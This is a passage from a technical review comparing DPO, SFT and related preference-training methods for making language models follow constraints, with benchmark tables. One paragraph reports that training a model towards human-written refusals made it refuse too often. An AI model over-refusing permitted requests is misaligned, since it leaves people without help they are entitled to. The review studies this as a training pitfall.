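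In UltraIF, by contrast, DPO raised loose scores more than strict scores. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher, it added 6.7 points under loose scoring and 4.3 under strict scoring. With the smaller teacher and smaller dataset, it added 5.4 and 1.1. The models apparently learned to meet more constraints while adding more of the introductions, closing remarks or bold text that loose scoring ignores. A judge that answers questions such as "Is the email written in a warm tone?" is unlikely to reject a response for its opening line.

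Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that DPO can improve compliance with constraints even when the preference pairs aren't about constraints. General pairs raised the ShareGPT model's scores by 4.8 points on both IFEval and FollowBench. At FollowBench's hardest level, with five constraints, its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 38.6%, and the Conifer model's rose from 30.5% to 41.0%. But on IFEval the Conifer model gained only 1.5 points, and its lead over the ShareGPT model shrank from 7.4 points to 4.1. The Conifer model may have gained less there because Conifer's data had already covered some of the same ground as the general pairs.

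None of these gains can be attributed to the DPO loss alone, because the DPO stage also adds new responses, more training and often new instructions. A fair test would also train a model with SFT on the same preferred responses. The comparison between SPaR and SELF is the closest to this test here, but each method generates its own data during training, so they do not train on identical responses.

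DPO did little damage to other abilities in these experiments. In UltraIF's smaller run, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 43.9% to 47.6%, and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 48.6% to 48.1%. In the larger run, both scores improved, and the win rate on Arena Hard, a test of general conversation, rose from 16.0% to 31.4%. Cheng and colleagues report that SPaR also maintained or improved general performance.

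### How developers use DPO

Reports from 2026 on two families of small models show where DPO fits in a full training process. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. After SFT on fewer than 100,000 examples, they ran DPO for a single pass over more than 100,000 pairs, with β = 0.1 and a tenth of the SFT learning rate.

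They used DPO for writing, instruction following and safety. They think it helps most with tasks where people can tell a better response from a worse one but cannot list all the right answers. For instance, many different emails would suit the shop, so making the model copy one would be arbitrary. A reward model scored sampled responses for the writing tasks, while people built and annotated the preference pairs for constraints by hand. They name length control as a typical success.

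Their safety data is another example of pairs that teach the wrong difference. One option was to use human-written refusals as the preferred responses and the SFT model's unsafe answers as the rejected ones. The SFT model was very unlikely to produce those refusals, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The team instead prompted the SFT model to write its own refusals and used those as the preferred responses. Both responses in each pair then came from the same model, so they differed less in style.

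Instruction following improved slightly, from 2.143 to 2.178 on an in-house test scored out of 3, and writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593. Knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123, a larger change than the gain in instruction following, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe knowledge as essentially unchanged. The test has just over 300 prompts in five categories, so if the categories are about equal in size, the gain in instruction following amounts to roughly two extra marks across 60 prompts.

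Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, used online DPO for Mistral's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability q that one is better than the other. The loss uses that probability instead of naming a definite winner. For a margin m, such a loss has the form:

L = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

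If q is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4 and rises if the margin widens further. With a definite winner, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The softer version therefore reduces the pressure to push the probability of rejected responses towards zero.

The team reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. It also reduced endless repetition, because any response that fell into a loop lost automatically. For the reasoning versions, online DPO was the final training stage, after SFT and GRPO, and the reward model received the answers without the reasoning. This stage clearly improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model showed no significant gain on public tests but did better in internal human evaluations.

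In that reasoning pipeline, the GRPO stage already rewarded responses for the share of listed requirements they met. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues describe the later DPO stage as polishing conversation and instruction following. Their published benchmarks do not include IFEval or a similar test, so the size of any effect on compliance with constraints is unknown.

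## Preference pairs that change the instruction

In the preference pair for the shop's request, the preferred email has a full stop after "Ms Okafor" and the other has a comma. The pair does not include the reason for the preference. A model can lower its DPO loss by learning to use the full stop when the request says "without commas", but it can lower the loss just as much by learning to put full stops after customers' names in every email, whatever the request says.

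Reward models have a similar weakness. Lu, Yang and colleagues note in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) that these models often overfit to length and an overly agreeable tone.

More direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *mDPO* (2024) reports running DPO on 10,000 pairs twice, once with the images and once without. The model trained without images did about as well or slightly better on a test for invented details. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) removed a helpful caption from the prompt and measured how much this changed the margin by which a trained model favours the better response. After DPO, removing the caption hardly changed the margin. The caption may have added little because the model still had the image, but models whose margins changed more also invented fewer objects.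 Neither experiment tested constraints, but both suggest that DPO can leave a model insensitive to part of its prompt.

### Two requests and two emails

One remedy is to add a second instruction that makes the other response correct. For example, another shop might send the same request but want a comma after the customer's name.

| | Email 1: "Hello Ms Okafor. I am so sorry…" | Email 2: "Hello Ms Okafor, I am so sorry…" |
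|---|---|---|
| Request 1: without commas | fits | does not fit |
| Request 2: with a comma after the name | does not fit | fits |

A model that always writes full stops now gets the first request right and the second one wrong. It has to use the constraint to get both right. *VIBE* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an image editor, with requests such as "make the chair wooden" and "make the table wooden".

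*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), short for input-output preference optimisation, builds a loss around this table. If x₁ and x₂ are the requests and y₁ and y₂ are the emails, the matched group contains (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the mismatched group contains (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The loss falls as the total reward of the matched group rises above that of the mismatched group.

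As in DPO, log-ratios take the place of rewards. Let h(x, y) be the log-ratio for response y to request x. Each request appears once in each group, so the Z(x) terms cancel out again:

L = −log σ(β [h(x₁, y₁) + h(x₂, y₂) − h(x₁, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁)])

Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises email 1's log-ratio to +2 and lowers email 2's to −3 under both requests. The bracket is 2 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 0, so the IOPO loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. Ordinary DPO on the first request alone would have lowered its loss to 0.47. If the log-ratios are instead +2 for both matched combinations and −3 for both mismatched ones, the bracket is 10 and the IOPO loss falls to 0.31.

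Grouping the four terms by request shows that IOPO adds up the margins of two ordinary DPO pairs:

m₁ = β [h(x₁, y₁) − h(x₁, y₂)]

m₂ = β [h(x₂, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁)]

L = −log σ(m₁ + m₂)

Running ordinary DPO on both pairs would also stop the model from gaining by always writing full stops. It would even penalise the habit, since the two losses would total 1.45, up from 1.39 before training. IOPO's loss depends on the sum of m₁ and m₂, so it can be low even when one of them is negative. If m₁ is 2 and m₂ is −0.5, the loss is only 0.20, although the model favours the wrong email for the second request. The formula alone therefore gives no strong reason to expect IOPO to beat ordinary DPO on the same two pairs.

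### TRACE and the IOPO pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained on TRACE, a dataset they built, which has 119,345 training instructions and 1,042 test instructions. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to add 26 kinds of constraints to simple public instructions, check the results for redundant or missing parts, and write and rate the responses. They kept only responses with full marks in the training set.

Each instruction has between 1 and 15 constraints, averaging 4.4 in the training set and 4.9 in the test set. Only about 520 training instructions and 42 test instructions have ten or more. Annotators reviewed the test instructions by hand, but not the training instructions. In testing, GPT-4o scores each constraint from 0 to 10, and a response counts as correct only if every constraint gets 10.

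To make an IOPO example from an instruction x₁ and its response y₁, the same Qwen model follows these steps:

1. It adds, deletes or revises constraints so that y₁ no longer complies. This gives x₂.
2. It writes a response y₂ to the new instruction.
3. It rates y₂, which must get full marks.
4. It checks that the four combinations make sense.

Of the three ways to change an instruction, only revising a constraint reliably makes each response wrong for the other instruction. If x₂ adds a request for a phone number, an email that meets every constraint in x₂ also meets every constraint in x₁, yet the loss treats it as wrong for x₁. If x₂ deletes a constraint, a response that meets every constraint in x₁ also meets those left in x₂, yet the loss treats it as wrong for x₂. The final check may remove some of these cases.

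For the DPO baseline, the Qwen model wrote a deliberately worse response to each original instruction, whereas the rejected responses in IOPO are good answers to a different instruction.

### What IOPO gained

The table gives the full results. CFBench is a test of 1,000 instructions from everyday situations. It measures constraint-level accuracy, instruction-level accuracy and a score that gives priority to the most important constraints. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, and ORPO and SimPO are preference methods that need no reference model.

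| Model | Test | None added | SFT | PPO | ORPO | SimPO | DPO | IOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | TRACE: one constraint | 72.5 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | TRACE: several | 54.5 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | IFEval: strict | 51.6 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | IFEval: loose | 56.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
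| Qwen2-7B | CFBench: constraint | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | CFBench: instruction | 39.1 | 40.4 | 38.8 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | CFBench: priority | 50.2 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | ComplexBench | 68.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE: one constraint | 67.5 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
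| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE: several | 52.9 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval: strict | 74.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval: loose | 78.6 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CFBench: constraint | 71.4 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CFBench: instruction | 35.7 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
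| Llama 3.1 8B | CFBench: priority | 46.9 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ComplexBench | 63.2 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, IOPO scores 8.15% higher than SFT and 2.18% higher than DPO on TRACE, and 5.91% higher than SFT and 2.83% higher than DPO on the other tests. These figures are average differences in percentage points. The 8.15 is the mean of gains over SFT of 6.0 and 12.8 points for Qwen2-7B and 6.0 and 7.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The relative improvement would be about 12%.

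By subtraction, DPO beat SFT by 5.97 points on TRACE and 3.08 on the other tests. The gain from SFT to DPO was nearly three times the gain from DPO to IOPO on TRACE, and about equal to it on the other tests.

Outside TRACE, IFEval supplies a third of the scores but accounts for 70% of IOPO's total gain over DPO. The average gain on CFBench and ComplexBench is 1.3 points. Part of the IFEval gain arises because DPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's original strict score by 2.8 points, while IOPO raised it by 3.9.

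IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO. A simplified version that leaves out (x₂, y₂) needs about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO and gains 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 for IOPO.

### Rejected responses from a shortened instruction

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without a stronger model. The model being trained breaks an instruction into constraints and randomly drops 30% of them, but never the first, which usually defines the task. It then answers both versions. The answer to the full instruction becomes the preferred response, and the other is rejected. *CARL* (2026) uses the same kind of pair to train models for planning.

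If the shop's request no longer bans commas, the model will probably write "Dear Ms Okafor," and the rejected email will contain a natural mistake. But the pairs aren't checked, so the rejected email might have no commas by chance, or the preferred one might still break the ban. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a poem that does not mention the moon, but the preferred poem begins with "Moonlight".

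Unlike IOPO, MuSC keeps the full instruction for both responses when it calculates the preference. The shortened instruction affects the loss only through weights on individual tokens. These depend on entropy, which is low when the model is fairly sure of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible:

weight in the preferred response = entropy with the full instruction / entropy with the shortened one

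The rejected response uses the inverse, and no weight can exceed 2. Suppose the entropy after "Ms Okafor" is 0.4 with the ban on commas and 0.8 without it. A comma there in the rejected email gets a weight of 2, so training pushes harder against it. A full stop there in the preferred email gets a weight of 0.5, since the model already seems sure of what to write. The weights measure the model's certainty, not its compliance, so they can emphasise the wrong tokens when the model is confidently wrong.

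With 2,000 existing instructions, Llama 3 8B's instruction-level accuracy rose from 24% to 30% on CFBench and from 62.4% to 66.9% on FollowBench. Qwen2-7B's rose from 36% to 44% on CFBench and from 59.8% to 62.7% on FollowBench. Results were similar when the models wrote their own instructions. Larger models gained less on CFBench, with Qwen2.5-1.5B improving by 11 points and Qwen2.5-32B by 5.

### Reversing the constraints a response misses

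Ranking responses by the number of constraints they meet can produce misleading preference pairs. Suppose one email to Ms Okafor breaks only the ban on commas, while another has no commas but is too long and has a curt tone. The first meets four constraints and the second meets three, so the first becomes the preferred response. DPO then trains the model to favour an email with a comma for a request that bans commas.

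*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the request, replacing "without commas" with "with at least one comma". The first email then meets all five constraints and the second only two. Reversing the length and tone constraints instead makes the second email meet all five and the first only two. The two responses therefore give two pairs, and each response is preferred in one of them, as in IOPO.

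Their method, reverse preference optimisation (RPO), also asks for a wider margin when the responses differ on more constraints:

L = −log σ(β h⁺ − β h⁻ − γg)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and g is the number of constraints that only one of the responses meets. The main experiments use γ = 0.05, so the three differences between the emails add 0.15 to the margin.

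Reversal is most useful for long lists of constraints. When Huang, Lin and colleagues sampled five responses to each request, the preferred response met every constraint in 59% of pairs if the request had fewer than five constraints, but in only 23% if it had five or more.

The table compares RPO with DPO. SysBench tests whether a model follows an operator's standing instructions over five-turn conversations, and its figures are instruction-level accuracy. The Multi-IF figures are averages over three turns in English and Chinese.

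| Model | SysBench: original | SysBench: DPO | SysBench: RPO | Multi-IF: original | Multi-IF: DPO | Multi-IF: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.1 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.2 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

RPO beat DPO on both tests for every model. On Multi-IF, where DPO barely improved on the original models, RPO added about three points.

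The claim that every preferred response is perfect is too strong. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 8.4% were unacceptable and another 2.4% involved constraints with no clear opposite. For example, "end with an exclamation mark" was reversed to "end with a period", but a reply ending in a question mark fails both. GPT-4o-mini decided which constraints each response met, and its mistakes also carry over into the pairs.

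With Llama 3 8B, MuSC scored 34% on CFBench when it dropped constraints and 28% when it negated them. It used the negated instructions to write new rejected responses, which differed too much from the preferred ones. RPO keeps the responses it already has and changes only the request, so MuSC's lower score with negation does not necessarily count against RPO's form of reversal.

### Constraints that partly agree

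*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, from August 2026, extends the idea to instructions that some of the same responses can satisfy. It sorts pairs of instructions by the responses they allow. For the shop's limit of fewer than 60 words, the variants might be:

- **Containment:** "fewer than 40 words" allows only responses that the original also allows, while "fewer than 80 words" allows all of those and more.
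- **Partial overlap:** "50 to 80 words" shares the responses of 50 to 59 words with the original.
- **Disjointness:** "at least 60 words" shares none.

In the overlap case, a 55-word email fits both requests, a 30-word email fits only the original, and a 70-word email fits only the variant. For the original request, the method ranks the 30-word and 55-word emails above the 70-word one. For the variant, it ranks the 55-word and 70-word emails above the 30-word one. A general preference for short or long emails would fail on some of these pairs, so the model has to learn where the limits are.

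DeepSeek V3.1 writes the variants and a separate checking function for each hard constraint. Each function must get at least five of six test cases right. In offline training, the same model also writes the responses, so the method depends on a stronger teacher model.

The table shows instruction-level accuracy after ordinary DPO, with 12,000 training examples for each method. The researchers trained one version on instructions from IFEval and another on instructions from IFBench.

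| Model | Training | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cross-relational, IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cross-relational, IFBench | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoIF | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cross-relational, IFEval | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
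| Llama 3.1 8B | Cross-relational, IFBench | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

The 90.7% needs some caution because the researchers split IFEval into 433 training prompts and 108 test prompts, so the model had practised on the same types of constraint. The version trained on IFBench gives a fairer estimate of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, about 11 points. The method changed the IFEval score of the newer Qwen3-8B, which started at 89.4%, by less than half a point, though it added three or four points on IFBench.

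The comparison does not include IOPO, MuSC or RPO, so it does not show whether the wider range of relationships beats those methods.

### The loss and the data

IOPO changes both the loss and the data, so its lead over DPO could come from either. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that uses all four instruction-response combinations but applies the ordinary DPO loss to each instruction separately. Similar comparisons exist for MuSC, with the token weights removed, and for RPO, with γ set to 0.

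The IOPO rows show the average of the eight scores in the earlier table. The MuSC rows show instruction-level accuracy on CFBench, and the RPO rows show it on SysBench. For MuSC, the ordinary pairs come from Self-Reward, in which a model judges several of its own responses to one instruction.

| Method | Model | Ordinary pairs | New pairs, ordinary loss | New pairs, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
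| IOPO | Qwen2-7B | 63.9 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| IOPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| MuSC, self-written instructions | Llama 3 8B | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| MuSC, existing instructions | Llama 3 8B | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| RPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| RPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

The new pairs helped in every row, even with the ordinary loss. They account for a little under half of IOPO's gain, and nearly all of their contribution was on IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B's strict score on IFEval rose from 71.5% to 77.9% with the new pairs, and adding the new loss raised it only to 78.2%. On the other tests, the new pairs made little difference on average, and most of the gain came from the new loss.

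That part of the gain may have a simpler cause than comparing instructions. When the two margins in IOPO are equal, adding them has the same effect as doubling β in ordinary DPO, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both methods. Running DPO on the same pairs with β = 0.2 would test this explanation.

The reversed requests account for about two thirds of RPO's gain on SysBench. The benefit of the wider margin is less certain, because Llama 3.1 8B's score moved between 69.2% and 71.3% as γ changed, with no clear trend. The number of pairs does not explain RPO's lead, since RPO scored 70.9% with 5,000 pairs, while DPO scored 66.7% with 5,000 and 66.8% with 20,000.

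MuSC's figures are harder to interpret. The token weights added four points in one setting and nothing in the other. The paper also gives CFBench scores of both 30% and 34% for what appears to be the same model, so a four-point difference may not mean much.

Cross-relational preference learning uses existing losses, so all of its gain comes from the data. Removing disjoint instructions from the data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 90.7% to 82.9%, and removing any other type of relationship between instructions lowered it to between 84% and 86%. In a separate comparison of ways to check responses, the model scored 85.4% when a function checked each constraint and 80.8% when a language model judged whole responses.

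Adding pairs that change the instruction is therefore the sensible first step for a developer who already uses DPO. It needs no new training code, and the ordinary DPO loss provides a good part of the benefit.

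## The methods compared on equal data

The shop could add the hotel message to its prompt, fine-tune a model on corrected emails, or train it with DPO on pairs that include near misses. The gains reported in different papers do not show which would work best. In separate papers, SFT on AutoIF's smaller dataset gained 11 points on IFEval and ContextIF's examples gained about six, but ContextIF came out three points ahead when Zhong and colleagues ran both methods on the same base model.

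The two gains come from experiments with different starting models, teachers, training data and baselines. Even an unchanged model's score varies between papers. Under strict scoring, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct met every constraint in 74.3% of IFEval's prompts in the IOPO experiments and in 70.8% in Ye and colleagues' tests. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.5% for the same model. The 16-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than any gain from DPO on IFEval in the experiments above. It presumably comes from details such as the prompt template or the limit on response length.

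Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, provided that the paper changes one thing at a time. A few come close.

### Training on one constraint or several

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports early controlled experiments on models that newer ones have since overtaken. The first question was whether training instructions should have one constraint or several.

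They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the instructions in IFEval and FollowBench. The instructions it answered correctly were available for training, and the rest became the test set. They then made two equal-sized training sets of roughly 260 examples each. One contained mostly single-constraint instructions. The other contained IFEval prompts with more than one constraint and FollowBench instructions with four or five. They also added 10,000 ShareGPT examples to each set.

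The table gives instruction-level accuracy.

| Model | Test | Original | Mostly one constraint | Several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | FollowBench | 34.2 | 33.6 | 36.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | IFEval | 26.9 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | FollowBench | 32.6 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | IFEval | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.1 |

Training on instructions with several constraints gave better results than training on single constraints in three of the four rows, and in the last row the difference is one prompt out of 357. On FollowBench, training on single constraints made both models worse.

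After training on several constraints, Vicuna-7B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.9% on instructions with two constraints and from 37.3% to 47.5% on those with three, but fell from 30.9% to 22.3% on those with four. He and colleagues point out that the test contains only instructions that GPT-3.5 had failed, which may have made its upper levels especially hard. FollowBench's levels share the same starting requests, so some of the two- and three-constraint test instructions may also have been easier versions of training instructions, which would inflate the gains at those levels.

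### Who writes the training responses

For their main experiment, He and colleagues collected 1,467 instructions from public datasets and added constraints of the types that IFEval uses, usually three to five per instruction. They then obtained responses in three ways. The student, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, and the teacher, GPT-3.5 Turbo, each answered independently. For the third set, IFEval's checking programs identified the constraints that the student's response had missed, and the teacher revised the response to meet them one at a time, changing as little as possible.

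| Source of the response | Every constraint met | Constraints met | Ban on commas met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 6.4% | 41.3% | 0.3% |
| Teacher | 21.5% | 62.7% | 36.8% |
| Student, corrected by teacher | 35.0% | 68.3% | 70.9% |

The teacher produced better responses by correcting the student's text than by writing from scratch. He et al. think correction better captures small changes in an instruction. A simpler explanation is that the teacher received feedback from the checking programs on what was wrong when correcting, but not when writing its own responses. The experiment therefore does not show that starting from the student's text is better in itself.

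Correcting a response to meet one constraint also seems to have sometimes made it violate another. The student's responses met 77.3% of one group of constraints, such as including a postscript, but the corrected responses met only 68.1%. Nearly two thirds of the corrected responses still missed at least one constraint.

### Corrected responses and DPO

He and colleagues used these responses to compare three kinds of training on the same 1,467 instructions:

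1. SFT on the teacher's responses.
2. SFT on the student's responses after correction.
3. DPO plus SFT on the steps of the correction.

For the third kind, suppose the student's email to Ms Okafor is too long, has a comma after the name and lacks the required last sentence. The teacher shortens it, removes the comma and then adds the sentence. The four versions give three preference pairs, each with the final email preferred to an earlier version. In the last pair, the emails may differ only in the added sentence, much like the closely matched pairs in SPaR.

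The loss is the DPO loss plus the SFT loss on the final version. When trained with the DPO loss alone, LLaMA2-13B-Chat produced meaningless repetitions of the constraints. The learning rate, about 17 times higher for DPO than for SFT, may have contributed. The third result therefore measures a combination of DPO and SFT, at a different learning rate from the other two.

The table gives instruction-level accuracy on IFEval.

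| Model | Original | SFT, teacher's responses | SFT, corrected responses | DPO plus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 28.84 | 34.01 | 38.82 | 42.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 29.94 | 41.22 | 46.21 | 48.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.02 | 52.13 | 53.79 | 53.97 |

Every step improved every model, but better responses helped more than the change of loss. For LLaMA2-13B, better responses added 5.0 points and the change of loss added 2.0. For Mistral-7B, they added 1.7 and 0.2 points, and the 0.2 corresponds to one prompt out of 541. The two gains were similar only for LLaMA2-7B, at 4.8 and 4.1 points.

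These gains are probably larger than a developer would see on new requests. The training data used the same types of constraint as the test, and He and colleagues took some of the constraints' wording from IFEval's prompts. On 200 new instructions with three to five reworded constraints, LLaMA2-13B's accuracy was 9.5% before training, 15.0% after SFT on corrected responses and 19.0% after DPO plus SFT.

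Adding DPO did not always help models follow the shop's ban on commas. Mistral-7B met this constraint in 59.1% of the relevant IFEval prompts after SFT on corrected responses, but in only 30.3% after DPO plus SFT. LLaMA2-13B fell from 51.5% to 43.9%, while LLaMA2-7B rose from 7.6% to 24.2%. The figures are imprecise because IFEval has only 66 such prompts, but Mistral-7B met the constraint in 19 fewer of them with DPO added.

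### Unfamiliar and longer lists of constraints

The order could also reverse, with SFT ahead of DPO, on constraints that the training data did not cover. He et al. tested LLaMA2-13B on CELLO, a Chinese benchmark based on realistic complex instructions. The model scored 40.20 before training, 56.10 after SFT on corrected responses and 44.20 after DPO plus SFT. They suggest that DPO generalises less well to data unlike its preference pairs.

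On FollowBench, the two versions scored almost the same, with 42.4% for SFT and 42.8% for DPO plus SFT, and neither was much better than the original model's 42.0%. Both versions improved on some instructions and got worse on others. Accuracy on instructions that mix several types of constraint rose from 25.9% to 38.8% with SFT and 36.5% with DPO plus SFT. But training on hard constraints made the model worse at style constraints, a common kind of soft constraint, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.0% with SFT and 77.3% with DPO plus SFT.

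When He and colleagues instead kept the familiar constraints and put six or seven in each instruction, DPO plus SFT gave correct responses to 15 of 200 instructions (7.5%), each version of SFT to 10 (5.0%), and the original model to 2 (1.0%). DPO plus SFT was also ahead on individual constraints, with 53.1% against 49.5%.

### Fewer but better examples

He et al. also trained LLaMA2-13B on only the 515 corrected responses that met every constraint. As a control, they used 515 responses chosen at random. The figures show instruction-level accuracy on IFEval.

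| Training data | SFT | DPO plus SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 515 random examples | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| 515 fully compliant examples | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| All 1,467 examples | 46.2 | 48.2 |

DPO plus SFT on about a third of the data matched the results from the full set, provided that every final response complied. The filter also changed the mix of instructions, because responses to instructions with fewer constraints are more likely to pass. Instructions with five constraints made up 15% of the compliant set, compared with 30% of the random set.

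The table also shows that DPO plus SFT had a larger lead when there were fewer examples, at 5.6 points on the random set, 4.1 on the compliant set and 2.0 on the full set. One likely reason is that each instruction supplies several faulty versions as well as a good one, so the model gets more training material from it.

In this experiment, better data means responses that obey the constraints. Choosing generally good training examples does not have the same effect. Han and Huang's selection method improved some knowledge and mathematics scores, but the gains did not carry over to IFEval. They conclude that instruction following depends more on covering enough kinds of request than on the quality of each example. A well-written answer to a request without constraints does little to train the model to meet constraints.

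### Dividing a fixed number of examples

A developer who can collect only a fixed number of training examples has to decide how many should be single responses for SFT and how many should be preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested different splits of 100 to 20,000 examples. For instruction following, they took both kinds from Tülu 3 Persona IF, a public dataset built around constraints, and scored the models on IFEval. With 10,000 examples and an SFT share of 25%, for instance, the model would train on 2,500 responses and then on 7,500 pairs.

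Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, SFT followed by DPO was better, often with most of the examples used for DPO. This pattern held broadly across instruction following, summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, and for several sizes of Llama and Qwen models.

Training with DPO alone worked poorly. Small models hardly improved, and larger ones improved at instruction following only with a lot of data. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to a "cold start". Their models were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer requests. If such a model rarely produces anything like the preferred response, DPO has to move it far from the reference model, which the loss penalizes. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget fixed much of the problem in mathematics, but the benefit of adding SFT was more gradual in instruction following.

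He and colleagues found that a method using DPO beat SFT with only 515 instructions, which seems to conflict with this. But their models had already learned to answer requests, and their loss included an SFT term. The shop would probably start from a similar model, so having few examples is a weaker reason for it to avoid preference pairs.

Counting examples also treats a response and a preference pair as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, an SFT response cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. They found SFT the better investment only for small budgets or when writing a response was much cheaper than judging a pair. For hard constraints, a program can judge the pair at almost no cost.

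### SFT and DPO over four training runs

Most of these experiments train each model only once, so a small difference could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues repeated theirs with four random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes over the data for each method.

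The SFT version was trained on 10,000 preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the DPO version on 10,000 pairs from the same dataset. The table shows the mean IFEval score and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Training | Instruction-level accuracy | Constraint-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.7 | 65.2 |
| SFT | 52.3 ± 0.6 | 63.5 ± 0.7 |
| DPO | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 66.5 ± 0.6 |

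DPO's lead of 2.6 points over SFT is about four times the variation between runs, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it. But using several seeds does not remove the uncertainty from having only 541 test prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO raised the score by 0.7 points, from 58.5% to 59.2%, and there was no SFT version for comparison.

SFT also lowered this Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 7.41 to 6.71 out of 10, while DPO lowered it only to 7.08. The model was already instruction-tuned, and training it to imitate UltraFeedback's responses seems to have made it worse.

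A smaller experiment suggests that the source of the responses was part of the problem. Yao and colleagues had the Mistral model write its own responses, and other models scored them for helpfulness, accuracy and concision. SFT on the best 951 brought IFEval accuracy to 55.0%, about the same as DPO on 10,000 pairs. The two results are not strictly comparable, because this run updated all the model's weights while the main comparison trained only a small set of added weights. Still, the result agrees with He and colleagues' finding that SFT works better on the student's own responses once they have been corrected or filtered.

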